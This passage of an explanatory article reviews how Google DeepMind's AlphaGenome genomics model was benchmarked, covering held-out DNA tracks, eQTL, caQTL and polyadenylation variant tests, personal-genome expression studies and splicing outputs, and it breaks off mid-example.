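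The API and AlphaGenome Atlas have stricter rules on training. According to Google DeepMind's *FAQs*, users may not train any machine learning models on the outputs. The terms also prohibit using the outputs to make clinical decisions. Companies can get access through Google Cloud.

Google DeepMind now recommends AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses but keeps the original available. The original is still the version to use for reproducing the published results, predicting PRO-cap, and scoring a variant in all tissues at once. It also reports quantile scores, while AlphaGenome 2 reports only raw ones.

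## Tests on DNA the model had not seen

The most basic test of AlphaGenome is whether it can predict laboratory measurements along DNA it did not train on. Avsec and colleagues tested the models from the four cross-validation folds, each trained on three quarters of the reference genome. They ran the final test on the held-out DNA only once, after finalizing the data and the training.

One example is a 1 Mb stretch of chromosome 19 that includes *LDLR*, from about position 10.59 million to 11.64 million, in HepG2 liver cancer cells. Avsec and colleagues plot the predicted and measured tracks together for RNA-seq, DNase-seq, ATAC-seq, the histone mark H3K27ac and binding of CTCF, a protein that helps to fold DNA, along with a contact map. They report close agreement. The model had not seen this stretch of DNA, but its training data included HepG2 tracks from the rest of the genome.

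A single example can't show typical accuracy, so the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation (r) between predicted and measured values for each track across all the test stretches. A model gets a high r mainly by predicting peaks in the right places. For example, if five neighbouring bins have measured values of 0, 1, 20, 2 and 0, and a model predicts 1, 1, 12, 3 and 1, r is 0.99 even though the predicted peak is 40% too low.

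### Results for each readout

Google DeepMind's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists 20 of the 24 track tests. The table shows those scored by the correlation along a track or contact map. The other model's score is approximate because it is calculated from AlphaGenome's score and the published gain.

| Readout | Assay | Resolution | Other model | Other model's r | AlphaGenome's r | Gain |
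|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription initiation | CAGE | 32 bp | Borzoi | 0.71 | 0.74 | 4.4% |
| Transcription initiation | CAGE | 128 bp | Enformer | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.3% |
| DNA contacts | Micro-C | 4,000 bp | Orca | 0.74 | 0.79 | 6.3% |
| Chromatin accessibility | DNase-seq | 32 bp | Borzoi | 0.82 | 0.86 | 4.7% |
| Chromatin accessibility | DNase-seq | 128 bp | Enformer | 0.85 | 0.87 | 2.4% |
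| Chromatin accessibility | ATAC-seq | 32 bp | Borzoi | 0.55 | 0.57 | 3.4% |
| Chromatin accessibility | ATAC-seq | 128 bp | Enformer | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.7% |
| Gene expression | RNA-seq | 1 bp | Borzoi | 0.46 | 0.59 | 28.2% |
| Gene expression | RNA-seq | 32 bp | Borzoi | 0.75 | 0.78 | 4.6% |
| Histone modifications | ChIP-seq | 32 bp | Borzoi | 0.67 | 0.69 | 3.1% |
| Histone modifications | ChIP-seq | 128 bp | Enformer | 0.69 | 0.71 | 2.4% |
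| Transcription factor binding | ChIP-seq | 32 bp | Borzoi | 0.52 | 0.55 | 5.0% |
| Transcription factor binding | ChIP-seq | 128 bp | Enformer | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.4% |

The comparisons with Borzoi and Enformer each use the tracks that the respective model predicts, so two rows for the same assay differ in both experiments and bin sizes. Either difference could explain the rise from 0.57 to 0.72 for ATAC-seq.

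**Transcription initiation.** On CAGE, AlphaGenome slightly outperforms Borzoi and matches Enformer. On PRO-cap, its correlation for total counts was 15% higher than that of ProCapNet, a model built for that assay alone. The total count measures how much transcription starts in a region, regardless of the exact bases where it starts. AlphaGenome was trained on the same 12 PRO-cap tracks that ProCapNet's developers had selected.

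**DNA contacts.** Avsec and colleagues followed the Orca developers' test, which covers unseen parts of chromosomes 9 and 10 in two kinds of human cell, embryonic stem cells and skin fibroblasts. They converted AlphaGenome's predictions to Orca's coarser grid of 4,000 bp bins. Because the contact values already correct for distance, a model can't score well just by predicting that nearby places touch more often. AlphaGenome's correlation was 0.79, 6.3% higher than Orca's.

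**Chromatin accessibility.** ChromBPNet predicts accessibility at single-base resolution, so comparing AlphaGenome with it can also test the predicted shape of a peak. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how differently two tracks distribute their signal over the same bases. It is 0 for identical distributions, and lower values are better. AlphaGenome scored 0.46 for ATAC-seq and 0.51 for DNase-seq. Enzyme cuts are partly random, so even a repeat of the same experiment wouldn't score exactly 0.

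Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome improved on ChromBPNet by 1.6% for ATAC-seq and 9.5% for DNase-seq, although the model card gives 6.4% for DNase-seq. In their preprint, they compared total counts instead and reported larger gains of 8% and 19%. The evidence is narrow because they used only experiments that both models had trained on, four for DNase-seq and one for ATAC-seq.

**Gene expression.** AlphaGenome's 28.2% gain over Borzoi on RNA-seq is the largest in the table, but much of it comes from finer resolution. Borzoi predicts one value for every 32 bp, so the researchers repeated each value 32 times for the single-base test, and the resulting blocks can't follow the sharp edge of an exon. At Borzoi's resolution, the gain is 4.6%. The single-base result shows an advantage for anyone who needs to see exon edges, but it doesn't show that AlphaGenome is 28% better at predicting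 how much RNA a gene produces.

RNA-seq coverage also shows where RNA molecules end, and many genes have more than one possible end point. Avsec and colleagues compared the predicted and measured use of these end points in test genes. The Spearman correlation was 0.894 for AlphaGenome and 0.790 for Borzoi. Neither model was trained specifically on this task.

**Histone modifications and transcription factor binding.** AlphaGenome's lead is small for both. Its correlations for factor binding, 0.55 and 0.58, are well below those for DNase-seq. The gap may be partly due to measurement noise, which limits the correlation any model can reach and differs between assays, so it doesn't show that binding is harder to predict from DNA. For example, when the researchers selected AlphaGenome's training data, they set a threshold of 10% of fragments in peaks for accessibility experiments but only 1% for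 factor binding.

The remaining track tests mostly concern splicing and differences between cell types. AlphaGenome outperformed the other models on the ones listed in the model card.

### What a relative improvement hides

The percentages come from a formula in the preprint. If A is AlphaGenome's score, C is the other model's score and R is the score expected from random guessing, then

relative improvement = 100 × (A − C) / (C − R).

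For correlations, R is 0, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.14 counts as a 40% improvement, but the predictions remain poor. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as only 5.6%, even though it halves the distance to a perfect score.

AlphaGenome's largest gain over another model in any listed track test is 42.3%, for predicting how DNA contacts differ between the two kinds of cell. Its correlation on that test is 0.42, against about 0.30 for Orca. Its gain over Borzoi on DNase-seq is only 4.7%, but its correlation there is 0.86. The percentage gain is more useful for choosing between models, but someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction needs the correlation itself.

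### The overall tallies

AlphaGenome outperformed the best external model in 22 of the 24 track tests. It lost to Enformer by 0.3% in the CAGE comparison, and the other loss must be among the four tests missing from the model card.

A second set of 26 tests covers predicting the effects of variants. AlphaGenome matched or exceeded the best external model in 25 of them, up from 24 when Google DeepMind announced the model in June 2025. The additional test appears to be identifying causal eQTLs without training on that task. On that test, AlphaGenome was 1.1% behind Borzoi in the preprint and is 5.4% ahead on the model card, though the *Nature* text still describes the two models as comparable. In the one remaining test, a reporter assay of splicing, AlphaGenome trails Pangolin.

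These tallies count a win by 1% the same as a win by 40%. The tests also overlap, with DNase-seq and ATAC-seq coverage accounting for six of the 20 listed track tests. A different mix of tests could change how the models compare. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compared 40 genomic models on 100 tasks and found that rankings changed sharply between task categories.

Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome with the strongest single model for each task, but a researcher could combine several models. An outside benchmark, *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models*, includes a test of one such combination on variants from the clinical database ClinVar. Adding the scores of Pangolin and Sei, an older model of chromatin, gave better results than AlphaGenome, even though the pair used only 10 kb of DNA. The combination worked partly because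 it used AlphaGenome's method of scoring variants. The GUANinE team tested AlphaGenome only on this task because the API's terms at the time did not allow larger evaluations.

### Which readouts have variant tests

The 24 track tests cover all 11 output types, but the 26 variant tests leave some out. Avsec and colleagues say the variant tests cover gene expression, splicing, polyadenylation (which determines where an RNA molecule ends), enhancer–gene links, accessibility and transcription factor binding. The list omits histone marks, transcription initiation and DNA contacts, and none of the 17 rows of variant results on the model card tests them directly.

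| Readout | Tested on unseen DNA? | Direct tests of variant effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | Yes | eQTLs, paQTLs and enhancer–gene links |
| Splicing | Yes | sQTLs, rare variants, ClinVar variants and a reporter assay |
| Chromatin accessibility | Yes | caQTLs, dsQTLs and a reporter assay |
| Transcription factor binding | Yes | bQTLs for one factor, SPI1 |
| Histone modifications | Yes | None |
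| Transcription initiation | Yes | None |
| DNA contacts | Yes | None |

Even the evidence for transcription factor binding is limited. AlphaGenome has 1,617 human tracks for this readout, but the binding QTLs cover only one factor in one type of blood cell.

The three untested readouts do contribute indirectly to some results. For example, Avsec and colleagues trained a classifier to identify causal eQTLs using variant scores from all the readouts. The H3K27ac scores could improve that classifier, but this wouldn't show whether a predicted rise in H3K27ac matches a measured one. For now, there is good evidence that the model can locate H3K27ac along the genome, but much less that it can predict how a variant changes H3K27ac.

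### Outside reactions

When the *Nature* paper appeared, several scientists commented on the results in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome*. Xianghua Li, a geneticist at King's College London, considered the main achievement to be combining many predictions in one system. Li said that on each individual prediction the model performs as well as the best existing tools "but not better". In Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026), Lluís Montoliu of Spain's National Biotechnology Centre also stressed the breadth of the predictions. Neither Li nor Montoliu replied to the request to declare interests.

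Li's judgement is reasonable for much of the table above, where many gains are below 5%, but too harsh for some variant tests. For example, the correlation for predictions of the size and direction of eQTL effects rose from 0.39 with Borzoi to 0.49 with AlphaGenome.

Robert Goldstone, head of genomics at the Francis Crick Institute, thought the model did exceptionally well where DNA follows rigid rules, such as at splice sites, and called its predictions of gene expression impressive but imperfect. Google DeepMind has a laboratory at the Crick, but Goldstone did not work on AlphaGenome and declared no interests.

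Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute said researchers there had tested AlphaGenome with more than half a million new experiments, and that it performed very well but was "far from perfect". This is potentially stronger evidence than the developers' own benchmarks, but his comment included no scores or comparisons with other models. Lehner was not involved in developing AlphaGenome, but he declared some research funding from Google DeepMind or a small collaboration with it.

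Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who declared no financial conflicts with Google or DeepMind, called the results promising rather than final. Faisal wanted more groups to reproduce them and wanted tests that researchers had specified in advance. Reproducing the results became easier once Google DeepMind released the model's weights. Specifying tests in advance needs shared benchmarks, because developers who choose their own tests can favour their own model, even unintentionally. *GAME*, which runs any participating model on any participating benchmark, is one attempt to provide them. Another is *BEND 2.0* (2026), which tests whether models can help design DNA. It starts from the premise that nobody yet knows which features of DNA these models have learned well enough to guide experiments.

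### Why accuracy on unseen DNA is not enough

A model can predict an unseen region correctly for the wrong reason. Many promoters are rich in the letters C and G and also contain motifs that attract transcription factors. A model that learned only that DNA rich in C and G tends to be accessible would do fairly well on unseen promoters. But if a variant changed a G to a C and destroyed a motif, the share of C and G would stay the same, so the model would predict no change even though the chromatin might close.

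AlphaGenome has certainly learned more than this, but tests on the reference genome can't separate the two kinds of knowledge, because the motif and its surroundings occur together in the test DNA just as they do in the training DNA. To find out which one the model relies on, researchers have to change one and leave the other alone.

Nagai and colleagues add in their review that similar sequences occur on different chromosomes, so a model may have trained on a sequence much like one in the test set. Removing test intervals that overlap the training intervals doesn't solve this problem, because the similar sequences lie elsewhere in the genome. Nagai and colleagues conclude that current models have mostly learned coarse statistical associations, and that high accuracy on unseen regions does not guarantee reliable predictions for new mutations.

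AlphaGenome also had less independent training data than the number of tracks suggests. According to the abstract of a talk about AlphaGenome at ICLR, a machine learning conference, the model trained on just two independent examples, the human and mouse reference genomes.

Avsec and colleagues describe accuracy on unseen DNA as a prerequisite for predicting variant effects, but they did not assume that improving one would improve the other. In deciding how long to train the model, they balanced its performance on reference tracks against its performance on variants.

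## Tests on inherited differences in gene expression and chromatin

Researchers can use thousands of fine-mapped QTLs to test whether AlphaGenome predicts the effects of single-letter changes, which its accuracy on unseen DNA does not establish. They can check whether a model separates causal variants from others and whether it correctly predicts the direction and size of an effect.

Avsec and colleagues built their expression tests from GTEx data. They counted a variant as causal if its posterior inclusion probability was at least 0.9 and as non-causal if it was below 0.01, and they left out those in between. They scored each variant for the gene and tissue in which GTEx had found the association. For an eQTL in lung, for example, they used the lung RNA-seq track.

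| Question | What the test compares | Measure | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the variant causal? | 21,342 cases, half of them causal | auROC | 0.5 |
| Which way does it act? | 9,759 cases that raise expression and 7,916 that lower it | auROC | 0.5 |
| How large is the effect? | Predicted and observed effects in the same 17,675 cases | Spearman ρ | 0 |

A case is one combination of variant, gene and tissue. The 17,675 causal cases come from 6,208 variants, many of which appear in several tissues, so the cases are not all independent evidence.

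The causality test used a dataset that Avsec and colleagues took from Borzoi. In that dataset, a variant's distance from the start of the gene helped by itself to separate causal from non-causal variants, so a model could have scored well without recognising any regulatory DNA. To correct this, they sorted the variants into ten distance bins and randomly dropped non-causal ones until each bin held equal numbers of both, so that distance no longer predicted which variants were causal.

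### Results for gene expression

AlphaGenome clearly improved on Borzoi in predicting direction and size.

| Test | Borzoi | AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|
| Size and direction, all causal eQTLs (ρ) | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Size and direction, extreme scores only (ρ) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Direction (auROC) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Share of eQTLs recovered at 90% direction accuracy | 19% | 41% |

"Extreme" here means a larger predicted effect than about 99% of common variants. In the *Nature* text, AlphaGenome's improvement in predicting direction is 25.5%, but a rise in auROC from 0.75 to 0.80 is about 20% by the formula used for these comparisons. The 25.5% fits the rise from 0.39 to 0.49 in correlation, which reflects both direction and size.

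The last row of the table matters most to someone using the scores. If a researcher trusts only predictions large enough that 90% of them have the right direction, AlphaGenome gives a usable prediction for 41 out of 100 causal eQTLs, and Borzoi for 19. About four of AlphaGenome's 41 would still have the wrong direction.

AlphaGenome has little or no lead over Borzoi in finding the causal variant. Using expression scores alone, it reached an auROC of 0.68, which Avsec and colleagues describe as comparable with Borzoi's. A classifier that combines scores from all the readouts does better. The direction test includes only variants that fine-mapping has already identified, whereas this test also requires the model to predict little effect for non-causal variants. The expression score is therefore less useful for finding the causal variant in a block than for predicting the direction of a known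 variant's effect.

Performance on all three questions falls as the variant gets farther from the gene. Beyond 35 kb, AlphaGenome is still slightly better than Borzoi at predicting direction and size.

### An independent test in three populations

About 85% of GTEx donors have European ancestry, so the GTEx results provide little information about other populations. *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* (Sun, Mews and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaGenome and Borzoi on eQTLs from the blood of 668 people in an Alzheimer's disease study. The participants identified as African American, Caribbean Hispanic or non-Hispanic White.

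Both models did badly on eQTLs that had not been fine-mapped. Even within 3 kb of the gene's start, the correlation between predicted and observed effects was at most 0.138, and the predicted direction was right in only 50.2% to 54.7% of cases. Beyond 35 kb, the correlation was close to zero. For fine-mapped variants within 3 kb, AlphaGenome's correlation was 0.747 for African American participants and 0.804 for non-Hispanic White participants. The Caribbean Hispanic group had only four such variants, too few for an estimate.

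Much of this contrast probably comes from the test data, because a model that correctly predicts no effect for the neighbours of a causal variant will not match their observed associations. Sun and colleagues also found that AlphaGenome's and Borzoi's predictions agreed with each other much more often for fine-mapped variants than for ordinary ones.

The researchers then tested whether AlphaGenome could distinguish causal variants from non-causal ones, matching the two groups by distance from the gene. Fine-mapping identifies credible sets, which are groups of neighbouring variants that each probably include the causal one.

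| Group | Participants | Variants per credible set | Causal cases for AlphaGenome | AlphaGenome auROC | Borzoi auROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 224 | 21.7 | 79 | 0.820 | 0.837 |
| Caribbean Hispanic | 209 | 53.1 | 51 | 0.758 | 0.714 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 235 | 43.9 | 130 | 0.756 | 0.743 |

Both models did best on the African American variants, although the data behind these models are mostly European. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to fine-mapping. People with African ancestry tend to inherit variants in shorter blocks, so fine-mapping can narrow the candidates further and mislabels fewer of them. The result is therefore not evidence that either model represents gene regulation better in one population than in another. The two models also scored similarly, with Borzoi ahead in one group and AlphaGenome ahead in two, which fits their near tie on causality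 in GTEx.

### A worked example: rs9610445 and *APOL4*

The variant rs9610445 on chromosome 22 replaces the reference letter A with C and appears to disrupt a splice donor of *APOL4*. Avsec and colleagues illustrate its effect in the sigmoid colon, where AlphaGenome gives it an expression score of −1.52.

Expression scores are natural logarithms, according to *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) as well as the documentation, whereas accessibility and binding scores use base 2. The predicted level with the C allele is therefore

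e^(−1.52) = 0.22

times the level with the A allele, a fall of 78%. Someone who assumed base 2 would calculate 2^(−1.52) = 0.35 and report a fall of only 65%.

The score compares a sequence that has A with one that has C. Most people carry two copies of chromosome 22. If the two copies work independently, a person with one A and one C would have about (1 + 0.22) / 2 = 61% of the full level.

The effect observed in GTEx is −0.709, so the predicted direction is right. Its size can't be compared with the predicted −1.52, because GTEx's estimate is on a different scale. Avsec and colleagues therefore test whether predicted and observed effects have the same sign and rank in the same order, not whether the numbers match. They chose this variant as an illustration, and its score is among the most extreme possible, so it shows the model at its best.

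### Chromatin accessibility and transcription factor binding

For chromatin, Avsec and colleagues used benchmarks assembled by the developers of ChromBPNet. Most of the variants come from lymphoblastoid cell lines, which are white blood cells altered to keep dividing in the laboratory. One set has dsQTLs from 70 lines from Yoruba people in West Africa. Two others have caQTLs from about 100 lines each, one from people of European ancestry and the other from people of African ancestry. The team took AlphaGenome's predictions from its DNase-seq track for one lymphoblastoid line, GM12878.

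AlphaGenome did better than both Borzoi and ChromBPNet at finding causal variants and at predicting their effects. Its average gain over ChromBPNet in predicting effects was 8.0% across five accessibility datasets. For the African-ancestry caQTLs, the Pearson correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.74.

The other two accessibility datasets cover microglia, the brain's immune cells, and smooth muscle cells from the heart's arteries. For each dataset, Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome's tracks on a separate set of variants and kept the one that predicted best. They chose a track from macrophages, a related immune cell, for microglia and one from the heart's left atrium for the smooth muscle cells. A researcher can therefore sometimes use a related tissue when the right one is missing, but Avsec and colleagues needed variants with measured effects to choose it.

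The binding test covers SPI1, a transcription factor active in blood cells, in lymphoblastoid lines from 60 Yoruba people. AlphaGenome outperformed the alternatives at finding causal variants, and its predicted effects correlated with the observed ones at 0.55. The comparison with Borzoi is slightly uneven because Borzoi has no SPI1 track for GM12878, so Avsec and colleagues had to use one from another person's cell line.

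In silico mutagenesis gave a plausible mechanism for several of the variants with large effects. Some variants changed a motif for NF-κB, a transcription factor known to affect accessibility, and some of the SPI1 variants created or disrupted an SPI1 motif.

The caQTL correlation of 0.74 is much higher than the Pearson correlation of 0.39 for eQTLs. One likely reason is that fewer steps separate the variant from the measurement. A caQTL often changes a motif within the open chromatin that the assay measures, whereas an eQTL may act through an enhancer far from the gene or through splicing. The eQTL test also covers 49 tissues, while this caQTL test uses one cell type.

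### Predicting direction and predicting size

These correlations depend on how well a model predicts both the direction and the size of effects. Suppose four variants have observed effects of +2, +1, −1 and −2, and a model predicts +1, +2, −2 and −1. The model gets every direction right but reverses which effects are larger. The Pearson correlation is still 0.8. If we ignore the signs and compare only the sizes, 2, 1, 1, 2 against 1, 2, 2, 1, the correlation is −1.

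Avsec and colleagues report two correlations for each of three sets of causal variants. The signed correlation uses the effects as they are, and the unsigned correlation uses their absolute values.

| Variants | Measure | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| eQTLs, GTEx | Spearman ρ | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| eQTLs, GTEx | Pearson r | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| caQTLs, African ancestry | Pearson r | 0.74 | 0.45 |
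| SPI1 binding QTLs | Pearson r | 0.55 | 0.12 |

For eQTLs and SPI1 binding, most of the signed correlation comes from correctly predicting the direction of the effect. When a variant is known to be causal, AlphaGenome's score is useful for predicting whether it raises or lowers expression, but it poorly predicts whether the effect is larger than another variant's. For caQTLs, the score also predicts effect size, with an unsigned correlation of 0.45.

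The way researchers select QTLs widens the gap between the signed and unsigned correlations. A study detects a variant only if its effect is large enough to stand out from the noise, so the observed effects fall into a positive group and a negative group, with few values near zero. A model that puts variants in the right group will have a fairly high signed correlation even if it can't rank the variants within each group. With few small effects, the sizes also span a narrower range, which tends to lower the unsigned correlation. Errors in the observed sizes lower it further. The unsigned correlation of 0.10 therefore probably understates how well the model predicts effect size across all variants, including those with no effect, but it is the relevant figure for comparing two known eQTLs.

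The correlation of 0.73 for eQTLs with extreme scores is also signed, so some of the improvement over 0.49 may come from more accurate predictions of the direction of effect.

### Variants that move the end of the RNA

AlphaGenome has no separate output for where an RNA molecule ends, so its predictions for paQTLs come entirely from RNA-seq coverage. If a cell ends more of a gene's RNA molecules at an early site, coverage beyond that site drops.

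To score a variant, Avsec and colleagues add up the predicted coverage over the 400 bp before each possible end point, then compare the later end points with the earlier ones. If a gene has two end points and the variant changes the ratio of later to earlier coverage from 0.5 to 2, the ratio has quadrupled and the score is log₂ 4 = 2. A change from 2 to 0.5 would give the same score, so the test covers whether a variant is causal but not the direction of its effect. For genes with more than two end points, the method tries every way of dividing them into earlier and later ones and keeps the largest change.

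The test set has 613 causal variants and 1,950 non-causal ones. Avsec and colleagues randomly matched each causal variant with one non-causal variant at a similar distance from an end point, in a gene with similar expression. They repeated this matching 100 times. Half the variants in each round are causal, so random guessing gives an auPRC of 0.5.

| Variants | Borzoi auPRC | AlphaGenome auPRC |
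|---|---|---|
| Within 50 bp of an end point | 0.727 | 0.762 |
| Within 10 kb of an end point | 0.621 | 0.629 |

AlphaGenome has a modest lead near the end point and a negligible one in the wider set, where both models are only somewhat better than guessing. In silico mutagenesis showed that AlphaGenome had learned the standard polyadenylation motif and could detect variants that create or destroy it, although it sometimes underestimated their effect on expression.

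### From single variants to whole genomes

Each test above changes only one variant, but a person differs from the reference genome at many places. To predict one person's expression of a gene, researchers write that person's variants into the reference sequence, once for the copy inherited from each parent. They run the model on both copies and average the results. They then compare predicted and measured expression across many people, one gene at a time. Because this comparison measures only differences between people, correctly predicting that a gene is generally active does not improve a model's score.

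In 2023, Huang and colleagues and Sasse and colleagues reported in separate *Nature Genetics* papers that the models of the time were poor at predicting differences in gene expression between people. For many genes, Enformer predicted higher expression in people who actually had lower expression. Avsec and colleagues acknowledge this as a known weakness of such models and did not test AlphaGenome on personal genomes.

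Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, ran the test with GTEx data. Shen chose 300 genes, ranging from ones whose expression a simple statistical model could not predict at all to ones where it explained more than half of the variation between people. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with measured expression in 2,459 of 3,430 gene–tissue pairs (72%), while Enformer's did in 1,557 (45%). For the gene *CUTALP* in lung tissue, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and +0.82 with AlphaGenome.

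This is a large improvement in predicting direction, but the count of positive correlations includes very weak ones, and AlphaGenome's median correlation was only 0.07 higher than Enformer's. However, even a perfect model would have many negative correlations in this set, because the sign is nearly random for genes whose expression hardly depends on nearby variants. Simple models trained on the donors' own genomes and expression were more accurate overall. AlphaGenome significantly outperformed one of them, a linear model, in 218 pairs and another, a random forest, in 63.

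A second 2025 test, *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression*, reached a more negative conclusion, describing AlphaGenome and similar models as unable to predict differences between people in the expression of genes left out of training on personal data. The full version of that work, *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models* (Li, Luo and Huang, 2026), found that AlphaGenome performed best among the models without such training, though its correlations were still modest.

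| | Shen | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 953 GTEx donors | 100 people in the GEUVADIS study |
| Cells | 50 tissues | Lymphoblastoid cell lines |
| Genes | 300, from unpredictable to highly predictable | 200 in the main test and 287 in another, all with known eQTLs |
| Variants written into the sequence | Single letters, insertions and deletions | Single letters only |
| Prediction used | Average over the whole gene | CAGE signal in 1,280 bp around the gene's start |
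| AlphaGenome's result | Positive correlation in 72% of gene–tissue pairs | Significant correlation for 64 genes in the main test |

Li and colleagues used a lenient significance threshold that about 20 of 200 genes would pass by chance. With AlphaGenome, 64 genes passed, well above that number, but most genes had no detectable result. The predicted direction was still wrong for some genes, such as the immune gene *HLA-DQA1*, which had a correlation of −0.153.

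The two groups' measurements differ less than their conclusions. Both found that AlphaGenome improves on Enformer and that models trained on people's own data do better. The remaining differences could come from the study designs. For instance, the variant rs9610445 seems to act on splicing after transcription has begun. A CAGE signal at the start of a gene would show little of such a variant's effect, but an average over the whole gene could show it.

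### Why accuracy on single variants may not carry over

A QTL benchmark contains selected variants with strong evidence of an effect, but a personal genome also contains variants without such evidence. Near one gene that Li and colleagues examined, the people in the study carried 1,893 different variants within the model's input.

Small errors on variants that have no effect can add up. Suppose two people differ at 100 variants near a gene, and only one affects the gene's expression, changing its logarithm by 0.5. If the model is wrong by 0.05 on each of the other 99, in random directions, the errors typically add up to 0.05 × √99 ≈ 0.5. The combined error is as large as the real effect, even though each error would look negligible in a test of single variants.

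Errors in size also matter more when several variants act together. If one variant changes log expression by −0.3 and another by +0.2, a model that predicts −0.2 and +0.3 gets both directions right. But for a person who carries both, the true combined effect is −0.1 and the predicted effect is +0.1. The low unsigned correlation for eQTLs suggests that mistakes like this are common.

For other genes, one common variant accounts for most of the inherited difference in expression between people. If the model gets the direction of that variant's effect wrong, it will rank people in roughly the reverse order, and the correlation for the whole gene will be strongly negative. A reversal like the one for *CUTALP* could come from correcting the direction of one variant's effect. Such a success can be limited, as Shen found with *ABI3*. AlphaGenome's correlation for this gene was about 0.45, and it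 correctly divided people into high-expression and low-expression groups, but its predictions within each group had almost no relationship to the measurements.

The contrast between single variants and whole genomes also appears for chromatin. Li and colleagues added up AlphaGenome's predicted ATAC-seq signal over each gene and compared it with measurements in lymphoblastoid cells from different people. The average correlation across people was 0.168. AlphaGenome's predictions for single causal caQTLs in the same cell type had a correlation of 0.74. The gap is large, although the figures are not directly comparable because the tests differ in more than the number of variants.

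Even a perfect model of DNA would not reach a correlation of 1, because age, health, laboratory conditions and measurement error also affect expression. Linear methods such as PrediXcan give a practical reference point. *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, by Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026), describes how these methods predict a gene's expression from the number of copies of each common variant a person carries, ignoring the surrounding sequence. In Li and colleagues' test, a PrediXcan-style model trained separately on each gene reached an average correlation of only 0.216 on the set of 287 genes. AlphaGenome scored well below that, even for genes whose expression depended more strongly on nearby variants.

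### Training on people's genomes

AlphaGenome was trained only on reference genomes. Several groups have tried to address this limitation in other models by training them on many people's DNA and gene expression. This improves predictions for people who weren't in the training data, but not for genes that were left out of it.

In *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* (2026), Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard fine-tuned Enformer on blood samples from 670 GTEx donors, pairing each person's DNA with their measured expression of about 300 genes. Fine-tuning improved predictions of expression differences between new people for those genes, but not for other genes.

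*BEND 2.0* includes a similar experiment with simple linear models, 729 people and 557 genes on chromosome 22. As a control, the researchers shuffled the genomes among people from the same population. For genes used in training, using the right person's DNA raised the correlation by 0.036 with 1 kb of sequence and by 0.062 with 8 kb. It had no clear benefit for new gene regions.

In *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain that the pattern arises because models trained on personal genomes mainly learn which particular variants predict a gene's expression, rather than rules of gene regulation that apply elsewhere in the genome. A linear method learns the same kind of thing, which is why it can beat AlphaGenome on common variants in well-studied genes. But a linear method can't predict the effect of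 a variant that was absent from its training data, which is where a sequence model would be most useful.

Training on more people may not improve predictions for new genes. When Li and colleagues increased the number of people in training from 50 to 250, predictions for familiar genes kept improving, but the correlation for new genes stayed near zero.

When they gave their model, xDecoder, each person's measured ATAC-seq signal along with the DNA, the average correlation for new genes rose from −0.003 to 0.129. But simply adding up the ATAC-seq signal near each gene, without using the DNA, gave 0.140. Li and colleagues conclude that models that use only DNA do not yet reliably infer how accessible a particular person's chromatin is. Some of that information may not be in the DNA, because accessibility also varies with the state of the cells. The experiment doesn't separate inherited differences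 in accessibility, which a better sequence model could in principle predict, from the rest.

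## Tests of splicing predictions

A model that predicts a person's gene expression poorly may still predict splicing well, because the cell finds the ends of an intron by short motifs. Nearly all human introns begin with GT and end with AG, and changing one of those letters usually stops the splice site from working. Avsec and colleagues describe disrupted splicing as one of the main ways variants cause disease. Splicing is also a demanding test for AlphaGenome because SpliceAI and Pangolin, which predict only splicing, already performed well.

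### Sites, usage and junctions

Of AlphaGenome's three splicing outputs (splice sites, splice site usage and splice junctions), the junctions are the one that the older splicing models lack.

To see what the junctions add, take an exon that can begin at acceptor A1 or at A2, four bases further along. The exon before it can end at donor D1 or at D2, also four bases further along. In some tissue, the cell uses each of the four sites half the time. Two different sets of RNA would fit those numbers:

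| Junction | Length of the RNA | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 to A1 | Normal | 50 | 0 |
| D1 to A2 | Four letters shorter | 0 | 50 |
| D2 to A1 | Four letters longer | 0 | 50 |
| D2 to A2 | Normal | 50 | 0 |

The cell translates RNA three letters at a time, so adding or removing four letters changes how it reads everything that follows. Every RNA has the normal length in pattern 1, but none does in pattern 2, where the gene probably makes no working protein. The usage of every site is 0.5 in both patterns, so only the junction counts distinguish them.

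Junction counts also depend on how strongly the cell expresses the gene. To look at splicing alone, researchers divide each count by a total. If n(D, A) is the count for donor D joined to acceptor A, then

PSI5(D, A) = n(D, A) / (sum of n over all acceptors joined to D),

PSI3(D, A) = n(D, A) / (sum of n over all donors joined to A).

Google DeepMind's *Deriving PSI3/5 values from splicing scores* calculates PSI ("percent spliced in") values for predicted junctions in *APOL4* in T cells. From one donor, 63% of the predicted splicing goes to one acceptor, 22% to another five bases away, and 15% to a third about 3.5 kb farther on.

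RNA-seq coverage is a fourth way to detect splicing errors. If the cell fails to remove an intron, no new junction forms, but coverage inside the intron rises. Coverage can also fall across the whole gene if the faulty RNA is unstable.

### Two variants, output by output

One GTEx sample carries a four-letter deletion in the gene *DLG1* on chromosome 3, where the reference letters TACTC have become T. In the tibial artery, which runs down the lower leg, cells with this deletion skip an exon. Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome's predictions for the two versions of the sequence:

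- **Splice site usage** falls substantially at the affected exon.
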